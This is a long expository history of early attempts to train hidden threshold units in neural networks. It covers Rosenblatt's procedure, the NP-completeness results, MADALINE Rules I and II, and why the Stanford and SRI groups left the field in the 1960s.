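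Widrow and Hoff had removed one such zero by calculating the error from the output unit's weighted sum. This gets rid of f′(s), but f′(u) is still zero. Removing the thresholds from A and B as well would make the slopes usable and the hidden units useless. The output unit's sum would then be

(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5) − (x₁ + x₂ − 2.3) − 0.5 = 1.3

for every input. Other weights would give other results, but a weighted sum of weighted sums is always just another weighted sum, so the network could do no more than a single unit. Hidden units therefore need an activation function that bends, and gradient descent needs one with a slope, which is why a smooth curve could later replace the step.

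The remaining factors in the product carry some information. The output is too high and B's outgoing weight is negative, so turning B on would help. By the same reasoning, turning A off would help. Some rules of the 1960s used this information by flipping hidden units, but it does not show how a change would affect the other three examples.

### Counting the possible hidden outputs

Another approach is to guess the missing targets. One could choose an output for every hidden unit on every example, check whether the output unit can then learn the task, and train the hidden units on the guessed values. Rosenblatt considered this and rejected it because it avoids the real problem of finding a procedure that does not require the solution beforehand.

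It also becomes impossibly long. In the example, two hidden units and four patterns allow 2⁸ = 256 assignments. Nine of them give the right answers with the existing output weights, but seven of these require A or B to compute XOR or its negation, so only two are achievable. In one, A computes OR and B computes AND. In the other, A fires for every pattern except (1, 1) and B fires only for (0, 0).

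With h hidden units and m examples there are 2^(hm) assignments. Ten hidden units and 100 examples allow 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹.

This count exaggerates the difficulty when there are few inputs, because most assignments are not linearly separable. By Cover's formula, a unit with two inputs can divide 100 points in general position in only 9,902 ways. Two such units allow about 98 million combinations, which a computer can check. With 20 inputs, each unit can divide the same number of points in more than 10²¹ ways. DasGupta, Siegelmann and Sontag (1995), in *On the Complexity of Training Neural Networks with Continuous Activation Functions*, show that if the numbers of inputs and hidden threshold units are fixed, the time needed to find suitable weights grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of examples.

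### Identical units stay identical

Rosenblatt proposed that a rule for assigning errors to hidden units should use only local information: each unit's own activity and incoming signals, its outgoing weights, and the errors of the units it sends signals to. He proved that such a rule can fail if it is also deterministic, meaning that it always makes the same correction in the same circumstances.

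If A and B start with the same incoming weights, bias and outgoing weight, they produce the same output for every example and receive the same correction, so they remain identical. Together they act like one unit with a doubled outgoing weight. The network can therefore compute only that unit's function, its negation or a constant, and none of these is XOR. Rosenblatt's proof used two inputs, two hidden units and two output units, with each input meant to switch on a different output. If all the weights start equal, the two hidden units can never develop the different connections that the task requires.

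Rosenblatt concluded that the correction procedure had to involve chance. But his proof depends on the equal starting weights, and random starting weights remove the symmetry even if every later correction is deterministic. Smooth units that start out identical also stay identical, so this obstacle is not specific to threshold units.

### Training three threshold units is NP-complete

Each of these arguments shows that one particular way of finding the weights fails. In the late 1980s Blum and Rivest, in *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete*, asked whether any method could always find them quickly. Their network is the one above, but with n binary inputs instead of two. Given a set of examples, the problem is to decide whether any weights and biases make the network produce the correct output for all of them.

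A problem is NP-complete if a proposed solution is fast to check and a fast method for finding solutions would also give fast methods for a huge range of other problems, including the travelling salesman problem. "Fast" means that the time grows polynomially with the size of the problem. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

Blum and Rivest, in their proof, treat each hidden unit as a plane that cuts the space of inputs in two. Two planes create up to four regions, and the signals reaching the output unit show only which region an input lies in. In the XOR network the two boundaries are parallel lines, and the output unit fires for points in the strip between them. The network gets (1, 1) wrong because B's line lies beyond that corner, leaving the corner inside the strip.

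The proof then restates another NP-complete problem, set splitting, as a training problem. Set splitting is the problem of deciding whether the members of a set can be divided into two groups so that no given subset ends up entirely in one group. For example, if the members are 1, 2 and 3 and the subsets are {1, 2} and {2, 3}, putting 2 in one group and 1 and 3 in the other solves the problem.

Blum and Rivest give each member its own input. The training set contains a negative example for each member, with only that input on, and a positive example for each subset, with all its members on. The pattern with every input off is also positive. If the output unit computes AND, the solution to the set-splitting problem supplies the hidden weights. The hidden unit for a group has a weight of −1 for each member of the group, a weight of n for each other member, and a bias of ½. With n = 3, this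 gives:

| Input | Target | Sum of unit for {2} | Sum of unit for {1, 3} | AND of the two outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 3.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0 | −0.5 | 3.5 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 3.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| (0, 1, 1) | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 |

Conversely, any weights that classify every example correctly give a split. Each single-member example must turn off at least one hidden unit, and that unit determines the member's group. If all the members of a subset turned off the same unit, each of their weights would have to be negative enough to cancel the unit's positive bias, so switching them all on together would turn it off too. The network would then reject the subset's positive example, which contradicts the assumption that it classifies every example correctly.

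With three more inputs and six more examples, the output unit can solve the task only by confining the positive examples to one region. A fast training method would therefore also solve set splitting quickly. Judd had published a similar result in 1987, but for irregular networks in which the number of hidden units grew with the number of inputs. Judd's problem remained NP-complete even if the network had to get only two-thirds of the examples right.

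### What the hardness result explains

Blum and Rivest proved this theorem because backpropagation, which trains smooth units, ran very slowly, and they wondered whether the slowness was unavoidable. They were not trying to explain why researchers in the 1960s failed to train hidden layers. They left the case of sigmoid units open but expected it to be just as hard.

Later results largely support them. DasGupta and colleagues proved that training is NP-complete for a network with a threshold output unit and two hidden units whose output rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 and is flat on either side. They also pointed out that whether training is hard depends on the exact function, since mathematicians can construct artificial smooth curves that fit any set of data. For the standard sigmoid, *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete* (2021) credits Jones with a proof that training two hidden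 units and a linear output unit is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the NP-complete problems. Vu (1997) proved in *On the Infeasibility of Training Neural Networks with Small Squared Errors* that, for several classes of network, even getting within a fixed distance of the lowest possible error is intractable.

One reason for the similarity is that a sigmoid can approximate a step. If B's weights and bias were 100 times as large, its sum for (1, 1) would be −30, and a standard sigmoid would output about 10⁻¹³. *On the Computational Efficiency of Training Neural Networks* (2014) uses such steep sigmoids to extend a hardness result to smooth networks.

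Šíma (2002), in *Training a Single Sigmoidal Neuron Is Hard*, proved that even for a single sigmoid unit, it is NP-hard to find weights whose squared error is close to the minimum. For a single threshold unit, linear programming can find a perfect solution in polynomial time if one exists, but Hush (1999) notes in *Training a Sigmoidal Node Is Hard* that finding the best weights is intractable otherwise.

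The same pattern holds for the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a common modern unit that outputs its weighted sum if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Froese and Hertrich (2023), in *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension*, prove closely parallel results for ReLU and threshold networks. Both are hard to train even with only two inputs, provided that the number of hidden units can grow. Yet people routinely train ReLU networks by gradient descent, so NP-hardness cannot explain why threshold networks stalled and smooth ones did not. The threshold unit's lack of a usable slope at any sum can explain it. A ReLU's slope is also zero when its weighted sum is negative, but it is 1 when the sum is positive, so gradient descent usually has a nonzero slope to use.

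The theorems also concern the worst case. They imply that a fast method must fail on some sets of examples, but these may not be the ones people care about. Hush adds that the theorems do not rule out randomised methods that succeed with high probability. Changing the network can also make training easier. Blum and Rivest describe a variant of their network, with XOR as its output unit, that is also NP-complete to train if the inputs can take three values. A perceptron that receives the products of all pairs of inputs can classify any examples the XOR network can, and linear programming finds the perceptron's weights in polynomial time.

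Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar (2026), in *The Mathematics of AI Winters*, count the Blum-Rivest theorem among several formal barriers that made early AI fragile, but deny that such theorems by themselves caused the loss of funding and confidence. Counting the theorem this way is defensible because a task can be hard before anyone proves that it is. The theorem also supports Minsky and Papert's doubt that the perceptron's learning theorem would extend to several layers. Unless every NP-complete problem can be solved in polynomial time, no rule for training hidden threshold units can be guaranteed to find working weights in polynomial time whenever they exist.

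## Attempts to train hidden threshold units in the 1960s

In the 1960s, long before training hidden threshold units was proved to be hard, several researchers proposed rules for doing it. Training examples give targets only for the output units, so these rules also needed a way to set targets for the hidden units. Rosenblatt used a partly random procedure based on the signs of each hidden unit's outgoing weights. Widrow's group at Stanford instead used how close each hidden unit was to changing its output.

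### Rosenblatt's back-propagating error correction

In one chapter of his 1962 book, Rosenblatt let the connections from the retina to the association units learn as well. He called his method the "back-propagating error correction procedure" because it passes corrections back towards the retina if changes at the output do not remove the error quickly. After each pattern, it works as follows:

1. For each output unit, subtract the output from the target. A positive error means that the unit should turn on, and a negative error means that it should turn off.
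2. Start each association unit with an error of zero, and adjust this number for every output unit that is wrong:
   - If the association unit is on and its weight to the output unit has the opposite sign to the output error, its signal contributes to the mistake. Subtract 1 with probability p₁.
   - If the association unit is off and its weight has the same sign as the output error, its signal would help. Add 1 with probability p₂.
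   - If the association unit is off and its weight is zero or has the opposite sign, add 1 with probability p₃.
3. If an association unit's total is positive, raise the weights of its active inputs by a fixed step. If the total is negative, lower them by the same step.

An association unit whose signal already helps receives no correction. Rosenblatt had two reasons for including p₃, which allows a unit to be turned on even when its signal would do harm. At the start of training, some patterns may activate no association units, and the output units cannot learn anything about those patterns. Later, a unit with an unsuitable outgoing weight might stop responding permanently even though it is needed for other patterns. He kept p₃ small so that most changes would still go in a useful direction.

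The procedure can be tested on the XOR network from the previous section. The network's output for (1, 1) is too high, so the procedure turns hidden unit A down with probability p₁ and hidden unit B up with probability p₂. Either change, if large enough, would correct this output, but turning A off would make two other outputs wrong.

In some of his simulations, Rosenblatt set p₁ to 0.9 and p₂ to 0.3. With these values, each presentation of (1, 1) corrects A alone 63% of the time, both units 27% of the time, neither 7% of the time, and B alone 3% of the time. Suppose the step is 0.2 and only the hidden units' input weights change. One correction turns B on for (1, 1), which solves XOR. A can take two corrections without harm, but a third stops it from firing for (0, 1) and (1, 0). B has about a 56% chance of being corrected before A's third correction. Otherwise the network starts making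 new mistakes and has to recover from them.

The procedure would solve this example without chance, because if both probabilities were 1, it would correct both units at the first presentation. Rosenblatt needed chance for networks whose hidden units start out identical, and for his proof that the procedure works.

### A proof without a useful time limit

Rosenblatt proved that if a solution exists, the procedure finds one in finite time with probability 1. Every pattern must keep coming back, the output weights must stay within fixed limits, and p₁, p₂ and p₃ must all lie strictly between 0 and 1. The proof considers a table that lists the output of every association unit for every pattern:

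1. Suppose that the output units can learn the task from the current table. By the perceptron convergence theorem, they need only a limited number of corrections. The three probabilities are below 1, so there is some chance that the association units stay unchanged for long enough.
2. Suppose that the output units cannot learn the task from the current table. The three probabilities are above 0, so there is some chance that every association unit with an unsuitable output receives the corrections it needs. The convergence theorem applies to each association unit as if it were an output unit, so the network eventually reaches a table from which the task can be learned.
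3. The network can reach such tables again and again. The limits on the output weights stop the number of necessary corrections from growing between visits, so the chance of success on each visit never falls below some fixed value. Sooner or later a visit succeeds.

The result is much weaker than the convergence theorem for a single layer, which limits the number of mistakes. Rosenblatt noted that changing every weight at random until the errors stop would also eventually find a solution, if the weights are bounded. His procedure was meant to be faster, but the proof does not show by how much. If ten association units contribute to a mistake and p₁ is 0.9, the chance that none of them is corrected is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. The first step of the proof may require this to happen many times in a row.

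### Rosenblatt's simulations

Carl Kesler simulated the procedure on a Burroughs 220 at Cornell and an IBM 704 at New York University. The task was to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. Rosenblatt admitted that he had no quantitative theory of how such systems would perform. He also admitted that he had chosen small perceptrons to show the method to its best advantage; a small random hidden layer leaves more room for improvement.

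The first experiment used perceptrons with 50 association units, each with ten connections to the retina. Kesler ran the same 20 networks with the same training sequences for several settings of the three probabilities, including zero for all three, which keeps the hidden layer fixed. When the probabilities were large and the association units had low thresholds, learning became unstable and was slower than with a fixed hidden layer. The hidden units often changed while the output unit was still adjusting to their previous outputs, even if those outputs would have allowed a solution.

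Rosenblatt's remedy was to make the hidden layer change more slowly. In all the simulations he reported, the procedure corrected the output weights first and passed an error back only if the answer was still wrong.

The second experiment used only 20 association units for 40 different bars, so Rosenblatt expected that many of the networks could not solve the task with a fixed hidden layer. With fixed connections, networks with 50 connections per association unit did worse than networks with four. When the connections could learn, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1, the networks with 50 did better than those with four, which learning barely changed. Rosenblatt explained that when a unit has many connections, learning can preserve the useful ones and reduce the others to zero, but four connections leave little to select from.

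These results suggest that a hidden layer can need fewer units if it is trained. They do not show that the procedure can handle harder tasks, since larger perceptrons with fixed hidden layers could also learn to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. Rosenblatt also proposed training a perceptron on several tasks with one kind of picture, such as line figures, before teaching it a new task with pictures of the same kind. He expected the adapted hidden layer to help the perceptron learn the new task faster, but he reported no test of this.

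The backpropagation of the 1980s also sends errors back through the outgoing weights, but it calculates how much a small change in each weight would alter the error. Rosenblatt's procedure finds only the direction in which to correct each hidden unit, and whether the correction is made is random. It treats an outgoing weight of 0.01 the same as one of 10. It also ignores the size of a hidden unit's weighted sum, so a unit just below its threshold is as likely to be corrected as one far below it.

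### MADALINE Rule I

The Stanford group used this neglected information. Their network, MADALINE (for "many ADALINEs"), reversed the arrangement of the simple perceptron. Its hidden layer learned, and its output was a fixed logic device that computed AND, OR or a majority vote. Widrow and Lehr report that a hardware version from the early 1960s stored its 1,000 weights in memistors. They call its learning rule the Widrow-Hoff MADALINE rule, now known as Rule I. In their 1988 paper *Madaline Rule II*, Winter and Widrow credit the early rules to a 1962 thesis by W. C. Ridgway.

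Fixing the output unit as an AND, OR or majority vote removes part of the credit-assignment problem, because turning a hidden unit on can then never turn the output off. If the output should be +1 but is −1, the only change to a hidden unit that can help is from −1 to +1. The network's target is therefore also the target for every hidden unit that receives a correction.

Rule I corrects only as many hidden units as it takes to change the output, and it chooses those whose weighted sums are closest to zero. Correcting all of them would push each one to learn the whole task, which a single unit may be unable to do.

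Suppose five hidden units decide by majority vote. Each has four inputs of +1 or −1 and a bias, so it has five adjustable weights. For one pattern the target is +1, but three of the five units output −1. The last column gives the length of the smallest weight change that would bring each unit to its threshold, which is the size of its weighted sum divided by √5.

| Hidden unit | Weighted sum | Output | Smallest change to reach the threshold |
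|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.2 | −1 | 0.09 |
| 2 | −0.9 | −1 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.4 | +1 | Not needed |
| 4 | −1.6 | −1 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 1.1 | +1 | Not needed |

The majority needs one more vote for +1, and unit 1 needs the smallest change to switch. A full LMS correction moves its weighted sum from −0.2 to the target of 1. The error is 1.2, so each of the five weights changes by 1.2/5 = 0.24, increasing if its input is +1 and decreasing if its input is −1. The vote is then three to two for +1. The experimenter could also use a smaller step, so that the unit switches after several presentations.

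If unit 3 had a sum of −0.4 instead of 0.4, four units would output −1 and two would have to switch, so Rule I would correct units 1 and 3. With an OR device at the output, one unit at +1 is enough to make the output +1, so when the output should be +1 but is −1, the rule corrects only the unit whose sum is nearest zero. If the output should be −1, every unit at +1 has to switch.

Widrow and Lehr call the original idea behind LMS the principle of minimal disturbance. Choosing the unit whose weighted sum is nearest zero extends this principle from one unit to a network. Some disturbance of earlier learning is unavoidable. In the example, the correction raises unit 1's weighted sum by 0.72 for any pattern that differs from the current one in one input, and by 0.24 for any that differs in two. It lowers the sum by 0.24 for any pattern that differs in three inputs, and by 0.72 for the one that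 differs in all four. If unit 1 was close to its threshold for one of these patterns, its output for that pattern may change.

### Results and limits of Rule I

The hidden units start with small random weights, so different units have weighted sums nearest zero for different patterns. Ridgway found that when a pattern reappeared, the unit most likely to be corrected was the one corrected for it the last time. The units so came to specialise in different parts of the task, without being assigned them beforehand.

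He also found that showing the patterns in a fixed order could trap the weights in a cycle, so a random order was preferable. According to Winter and Widrow, Ridgway showed that the rules lead to a solution, if one exists, when the patterns are not presented in a repeating order. Widrow and Lehr are more cautious, writing that if the network cannot classify every pattern correctly, the rule tends to reduce the number of errors but can stop at a local optimum.

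Koford's experiments in the early 1960s indicated that a MADALINE can learn about twice as many random patterns as it has adjustable weights, the same ratio as for a single ADALINE. The 1,000-weight machine could therefore be expected to learn about 2,000 patterns. Capacity was practically the same whether an OR device or a majority vote combined the ADALINEs' outputs. Unlike a single ADALINE, the MADALINE could also learn classifications that are not linearly separable.

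Rule I depends on the output logic staying fixed. Hoff devised versions for every type of fixed logic, but a person still had to choose the type. The early networks also had only one output.

### The committee machine at SRI

The Minos project at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) used the same kind of network under the name "committee machine". A committee machine has an odd number of threshold units, all with the same inputs, and the majority decides the output. When the majority is wrong, training corrects just enough of the wrong units to reverse it, starting with those nearest their thresholds, as in Rule I. Olazaran's history covers Minos and MADALINE together.

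A committee of three can compute XOR, although no single member can. One member computes OR, another computes the negation of AND, and the last never fires.

| Input | OR | Not AND | Never fires | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The silent member turns the majority vote into AND, because both of the others must fire to form a majority. If it always fired, the vote would become OR. A committee can thus learn to reproduce other output logic by using some of its members as constants.

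Koford's result that OR and majority devices have the same capacity holds for random patterns, but the choice can matter greatly for a particular task, such as parity with ten inputs. In a network with an OR device, no hidden unit may fire for an even pattern (one with an even number of active inputs), because the output would then be wrong. But a threshold unit that fires for two different odd patterns also fires for some even pattern. At least one of the two odd patterns differs from the pattern with the highest weighted sum. Switching one of its inputs to match that pattern produces an even pattern whose sum is at least as high, so the unit fires for it too. Each hidden unit can therefore cover only one of the 512 odd patterns, and the network needs 512 hidden units.

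A committee needs only 11 members for the same task. Five of them fire if at least one, three, five, seven or nine inputs are active, respectively. Another five fire if fewer than two, four, six, eight or ten are active, respectively. Of these ten, five fire if the number of active inputs is even, and six fire if it is odd. The eleventh member never fires, so the committee reaches the six votes it needs for a majority only if the number is odd.

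A designer who knows the task can choose the right output logic, but a network meant to discover the task's structure from examples should ideally learn its output layer too.

### Attempts to train both layers

The Stanford group looked for rules that would train several layers, but Widrow and Lehr describe these attempts as unsuccessful. Other researchers were also interested in the problem. *Self-Organizing Systems 1963*, a volume of symposium papers (Garvey, 1963), includes R. A. Stafford's "Multi-Layer Learning Networks".

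Winter and Widrow explain why a trainable output layer complicates learning. If an output unit is wrong, changing its own weights can always correct it for the current pattern. But there may be no weights that work for all patterns, because the hidden units' outputs may not be linearly separable. The XOR network has this problem as long as B never fires.

The other remedy is to change the outputs of the hidden units. But if the output unit is trainable, turning a hidden unit on may no longer help to turn the output on, because learning can make the hidden unit's outgoing weight negative and later positive again. With several output units, a hidden unit can have a positive weight to one and a negative weight to another. Turning it on may then correct one answer and spoil another, so the targets for the output units no longer determine a single target for the hidden unit.

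In his 1965 book *Learning Machines*, Nils Nilsson of SRI wrote that there was no efficient procedure for training both layers of a two-layer network. Rosenblatt had published a procedure that was certain to succeed eventually, but nobody had one that reliably succeeded in a reasonable time.

### MADALINE Rule II

In 1987 Widrow returned to the problem with Rodney Winter and R. A. Baxter. Backpropagation was already well known, but it requires smooth units, and threshold units are easier to compute and to build in digital hardware. Their MADALINE Rule II extended the idea of minimal disturbance to networks in which every layer learns. It found which changes would help by trying them, whereas Rule I had relied on the fixed output logic.

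For a network with one hidden layer, the rule works as follows:

1. Present a pattern. If all outputs are right, change nothing and go on to the next pattern.
2. If any output is wrong, find the hidden unit whose weighted sum is nearest zero. Flip its output temporarily and count the wrong outputs again.
3. If there are fewer wrong outputs than before, make the flip permanent by correcting the hidden unit's weights. Otherwise, undo the flip and try the hidden unit whose sum is next nearest zero.
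4. After every successful flip, start again with single units, because a flip that failed before may now help.
5. If no single flip helps, try flipping two hidden units together, then three, and so on up to a chosen limit.
6. If errors remain after all these trials, correct the weights of the output units.

The rule applies trial flips only to the outputs of hidden units whose weighted sums are fairly close to zero, because flipping the others would require large weight changes. In networks with more than one hidden layer, it goes through the layers in order, starting with the one nearest the inputs.

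Rule II fixes the XOR network's remaining error with a single correction. For the input (1, 1), the weighted sums are 1.5 for A and −0.3 for B, so B is nearest zero. If B fires, the output unit's sum changes from 0.5 to 1 − 1 − 0.5 = −0.5, and the output changes from 1 to the target of 0, so the rule keeps the flip.

To make it permanent, the rule corrects B's weights with LMS, using a target of +1 for B's weighted sum. The error is 1 − (−0.3) = 1.3. Both inputs and the constant input for the bias are 1, so a full correction adds a third of the error, about 0.433, to each of the two weights and to the bias. B's weights rise from 1 to 1.433, and its bias rises from −2.3 to −1.867.

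| Input | B's sum before | B's sum after | B's output after | Network's output after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −2.3 | −1.867 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | −1.3 | −0.433 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | −1.3 | −0.433 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | −0.3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

B now computes AND, and the network computes XOR. The trial supplied what the examples lacked, a target for a hidden unit.

### When the nearest unit is the wrong one

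The correction worked immediately because the hidden unit whose weighted sum was nearest zero happened to be the one that needed to change. If B's bias were −4 instead of −2.3, B's sum for (1, 1) would be −2, and A's sum of 1.5 would be nearer zero. Turning A off also makes the output 0, so the rule would correct A towards −1. A's weights would fall to 0.167 and its bias to −1.333, and A would no longer fire for any pattern. The network would then be right for (1, 1) but wrong for (0, 1) and (1, 0).

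In this case the rule recovers. If the patterns keep appearing in the order (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0), (1, 1), the corrections that follow are:

| Pattern | Hidden unit corrected | New weights | New bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | A | 0.167, 1.25 | −0.25 |
| (1, 0) | A | 0.708, 1.25 | 0.292 |
| (1, 1) | B | 2, 2 | −3 |
| (0, 0) | A | 0.708, 1.25 | −1 |
| (1, 0) | A | 1.354, 1.25 | −0.354 |

A then computes OR and B computes AND, so the network solves XOR after six corrections in total. The corrections for (0, 1) and (1, 0) raised A's weighted sum for (1, 1) to 2.25, so B's sum was closer to zero when that pattern returned. The first flip was a mistake, but the rule could not detect this because a trial checks only the current pattern.

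### Tests of Rule II

Winter and Widrow tested the rule on tasks that were certain to have a solution. They gave a fixed network random weights and trained a second network to reproduce its outputs. Each input pattern had 16 bits, so there were 65,536 possible patterns. The training sets contained 650 or 1,500 of them, and the tests used 6,500 patterns outside the training set.

Performance on new patterns stayed close to performance on the training set, even when the training set contained only about 1% of all possible patterns. It also remained good when the network in training had more hidden units than the fixed one. However, a network could get worse during training before it improved again, so Winter and Widrow suggested stopping whenever recent performance was good.

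The rule rarely learned the whole training set, although it sometimes came close. Suitable weights were known to exist when the trained network had at least as many hidden units as the fixed one, so in those cases the rule had failed to find them. Winter and Widrow wrote that many applications would need more than 90% correct answers in both training and testing. They expected further refinement to achieve this consistently.

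### Why trial flips scale badly and get stuck

The number of possible trials grows quickly with the number of hidden units, and flipping one unit at a time may not be enough. Suppose the output is a majority vote of five hidden units and four are wrong. Flipping any one of those four still leaves a wrong majority of three to two. The number of wrong outputs stays the same, so Rule II rejects each of these flips and has to try pairs. Under Rule I, the fixed logic determined that two units had to change.

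With 100 hidden units, there are 100 ways to flip one unit, 4,950 ways to flip two, 161,700 ways to flip three and 3,921,225 ways to flip four. Each trial requires recalculating the output for the current pattern, and its result applies only to that pattern. Limiting the search to hidden units whose net input is near zero reduces the number of trials, but it can exclude the combination needed.

An accepted flip that corrects one pattern may spoil others, and the rule may reverse it when those patterns return. Winter and Widrow found that the same hidden units could switch back and forth without end. They recommended showing the patterns in random order. They also suggested treating a hidden unit's weighted sum as further from zero the more often the unit had taken part in successful flips, so that the rule would try flipping other units.

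Even so, training sometimes stagnated. The rule kept correcting the output units but accepted hardly any flips in the hidden layer. The output units could not settle because the hidden outputs were not linearly separable, and no small change to the hidden layer reduced the errors for the current pattern. Winter and Widrow concluded that the principle of minimal disturbance then had to be abandoned and the hidden layer changed, "perhaps drastically". Their paper does not specify how to choose that change, and a large random change can destroy much of what the network has learned.

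## Why the early groups gave up neural networks

By the mid-1960s, none of the groups working on hidden threshold units had a reliable way to train them. Widrow's group at Stanford and the Minos group at SRI left the field around then, while Rosenblatt continued at Cornell until his death in 1971. The fullest evidence about why the two groups left comes from Olazaran's interviews in autumn 1989 with Widrow, four members of the SRI group, Minsky, and two former officials of the Office of Naval Research (ONR), the Navy agency that had funded the perceptron.

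The interviewees were recalling events from about 25 years earlier. Backpropagation had since made the training of hidden layers famous, so they may have remembered that problem as more important than it had seemed at the time. Their dates also need checking. Widrow thought that Hoff had left Stanford for Intel in 1965 or 1966, but Intel was not founded until 1968. The main events, as far as documents and interviews establish them, were as follows.

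| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1961 | Minsky criticises perceptrons in his survey of artificial intelligence |
| 1962 | The Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) opens the office that will fund most American AI research |
| About 1963 | Minsky and Papert begin their joint study of perceptrons |
| About 1965 | Widrow's group turns to adaptive antennas and filters |
| 1966 | Funding for Minos ends, and SRI starts work on the robot Shakey |
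| 1969 | *Perceptrons* appears |
| 1971 | Rosenblatt dies |

### Stanford: from neural networks to adaptive filters

In 1962 Widrow was still optimistic about training two layers. He described a procedure that looked for the fewest changes to the hidden units that would correct the answer, and changed the output units only if no such changes existed. He reported successful experiments with three hidden ADALINEs and one output unit, and his group went on to larger networks. In 1989 he told Olazaran that his group had "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded" in finding a general rule. He thought this failure was the most likely reason he stopped working on neural networks.

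Widrow also had a better project to work on. His group was building antennas that could receive a signal from a chosen direction and automatically become less sensitive in the direction of any jamming. He described the device as a single neuron without a threshold, trained by LMS. It worked reliably, and he could prove mathematically that it would.

Echo cancelling on telephone lines, a later application of LMS, shows why such tasks suited it. Part of a caller's voice comes back along the line as an echo. The canceller estimates the echo with a weighted sum of recent samples of the outgoing voice, subtracts the estimate from the returning signal, and treats what is left as the error. Suppose a sample of 1 returns as an echo of 0.3, and the weight for that delay starts at zero. With a step size of 0.5, LMS raises the weight to 0.15, which halves the remaining echo, and then to 0.225, which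 halves it again. The returning signal provides a target at every moment, and the weighted sum is the useful output, so the canceller has no hidden units to correct and no threshold to remove the slope that LMS follows.

Widrow and Lehr credit Robert Lucky and others at Bell Laboratories with turning adaptive filters into major commercial products. One was the adaptive equaliser, which corrects the distortion of a particular telephone line. By Widrow's account, it let modems send four times as much data over the same line without becoming less reliable. He also reports that by 1989 even the cheapest modems contained a chip that ran LMS, his group's rule for training a single layer, so the rule was in daily use around the world. His laboratory had given up on training hidden layers and spent about 20 years on adaptive signal processing before it returned to neural networks.

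### SRI: from Minos to Shakey

Charles Rosen, who led the SRI group, remembered that money for Minos was running out and that "it was getting harder to do a little more each time". Nils Nilsson thought the group had gone about as far as it could. Both told Olazaran that they had failed to train more than one layer of weights, and Rosen called this problem "most critical".

The group was also interested in symbolic AI, which programs computers to reason with explicit symbols and rules. Two of its members, Richard Duda and Peter Hart, were impressed by a program that Larry Roberts had written at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory in 1963. The program turned pictures of simple blocks into line drawings and compared these with stored descriptions of the blocks' geometry. It thus worked with the parts of a scene and their relations, the area in which Rosenblatt had found perceptrons weakest.

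After three or four months of meetings to choose a new project, the group settled on a mobile robot. They hired Bertram Raphael, a former student of Minsky's, who taught them LISP, the main programming language of symbolic AI. Nilsson recalled that LISP "started to be more interesting than neural networks". The robot, Shakey, used a camera and an internal model of its surroundings to plan routes around large blocks and to move blocks from room to room. Rosen said it took him and his colleagues 18 months to two years to persuade ARPA to pay for it, partly because some of the people they had to convince disliked perceptrons. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) dates SRI's Artificial Intelligence Center, with Rosen in charge, to 1966.

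### Cornell: Rosenblatt's last perceptrons

Rosenblatt designed his second large machine, Tobermory, to recognise sounds. *perceptron* (Dobson and Mosteirin, 2025) also describes his simulations of networks with four and five layers of units. Some of these layers detected lines and edges, following David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's recordings from the visual cortex of cats. Because he designed these hidden units himself, he did not need a rule to train them.

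Rosenblatt was still making bold predictions in June 1963, when he told a reporter that a machine able to do everything an office secretary and receptionist did could be built within five years. He became a tenured member of Cornell's neurobiology section in January 1966, and divided his time between perceptrons, experiments on whether brain extracts could transfer learned behaviour between rats, and a method for detecting planets around other stars. Richard O'Brien, who headed Cornell's biology division, told Olazaran that Rosenblatt worked on perceptrons until his final years and that an enormous assembly of hardware filled a room of his laboratory. Rosenblatt never gave up neural networks, but he was working largely in isolation by the time he died in a boating accident on 11 July 1971, his 43rd birthday.

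### How much the missing training rule explains

Researchers already knew about the training problem in the 1960s. Hawkins pointed it out in his 1961 review, and Nilsson in his 1965 book. Discover's *We Almost Gave Up On Building Artificial Brains* quotes the view that the problem was the main reason neural networks fell out of favour that decade.

Rosenblatt, however, ranked the problem lower. His 1962 book lists 15 open questions, and the fourth is to find an efficient way of training the connections to hidden units. He described the first 12 questions as "mopping-up" operations in areas where some success was already known to be possible. He thought the "most baffling impediments" were separating a figure from its background and recognising abstract relations. A good training rule would not obviously have solved either.

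The lack of a rule for training hidden layers is therefore a convincing explanation for why the Stanford group gave up neural networks. Widrow had spent years trying to find one and gave its absence as his reason for stopping. At SRI it was one of several reasons. The lack of a rule cannot be a sufficient explanation by itself, because Rosenblatt faced the same problem and continued.

### The dispute over the effect of *Perceptrons*

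Minsky and Papert's book did not cause the Stanford and SRI groups to change direction, since it appeared about three years after both had done so. Many popular histories still blame the book for the decline of neural networks. *Historical Context and Timeline*, a set of university course notes, more cautiously calls it one important factor, and adds that people widely misread its theorems about one trained layer as proof that all neural networks were limited.

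Minsky's arguments had circulated much earlier, through his conference debates with Rosenblatt, a former classmate at the Bronx High School of Science. Rosen told Olazaran that Minsky had "knocked the hell out of our perceptron business". Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt at ONR, complained that many people at MIT disparaged both Rosenblatt's work and ONR's support for it. Papert acknowledged that the book was motivated partly by a belief that misleading attempts at practical applications of perceptrons were wasting money and research effort. Such a campaign could have influenced funders and colleagues by 1965, although neither Widrow nor Nilsson gave it as a reason for leaving.

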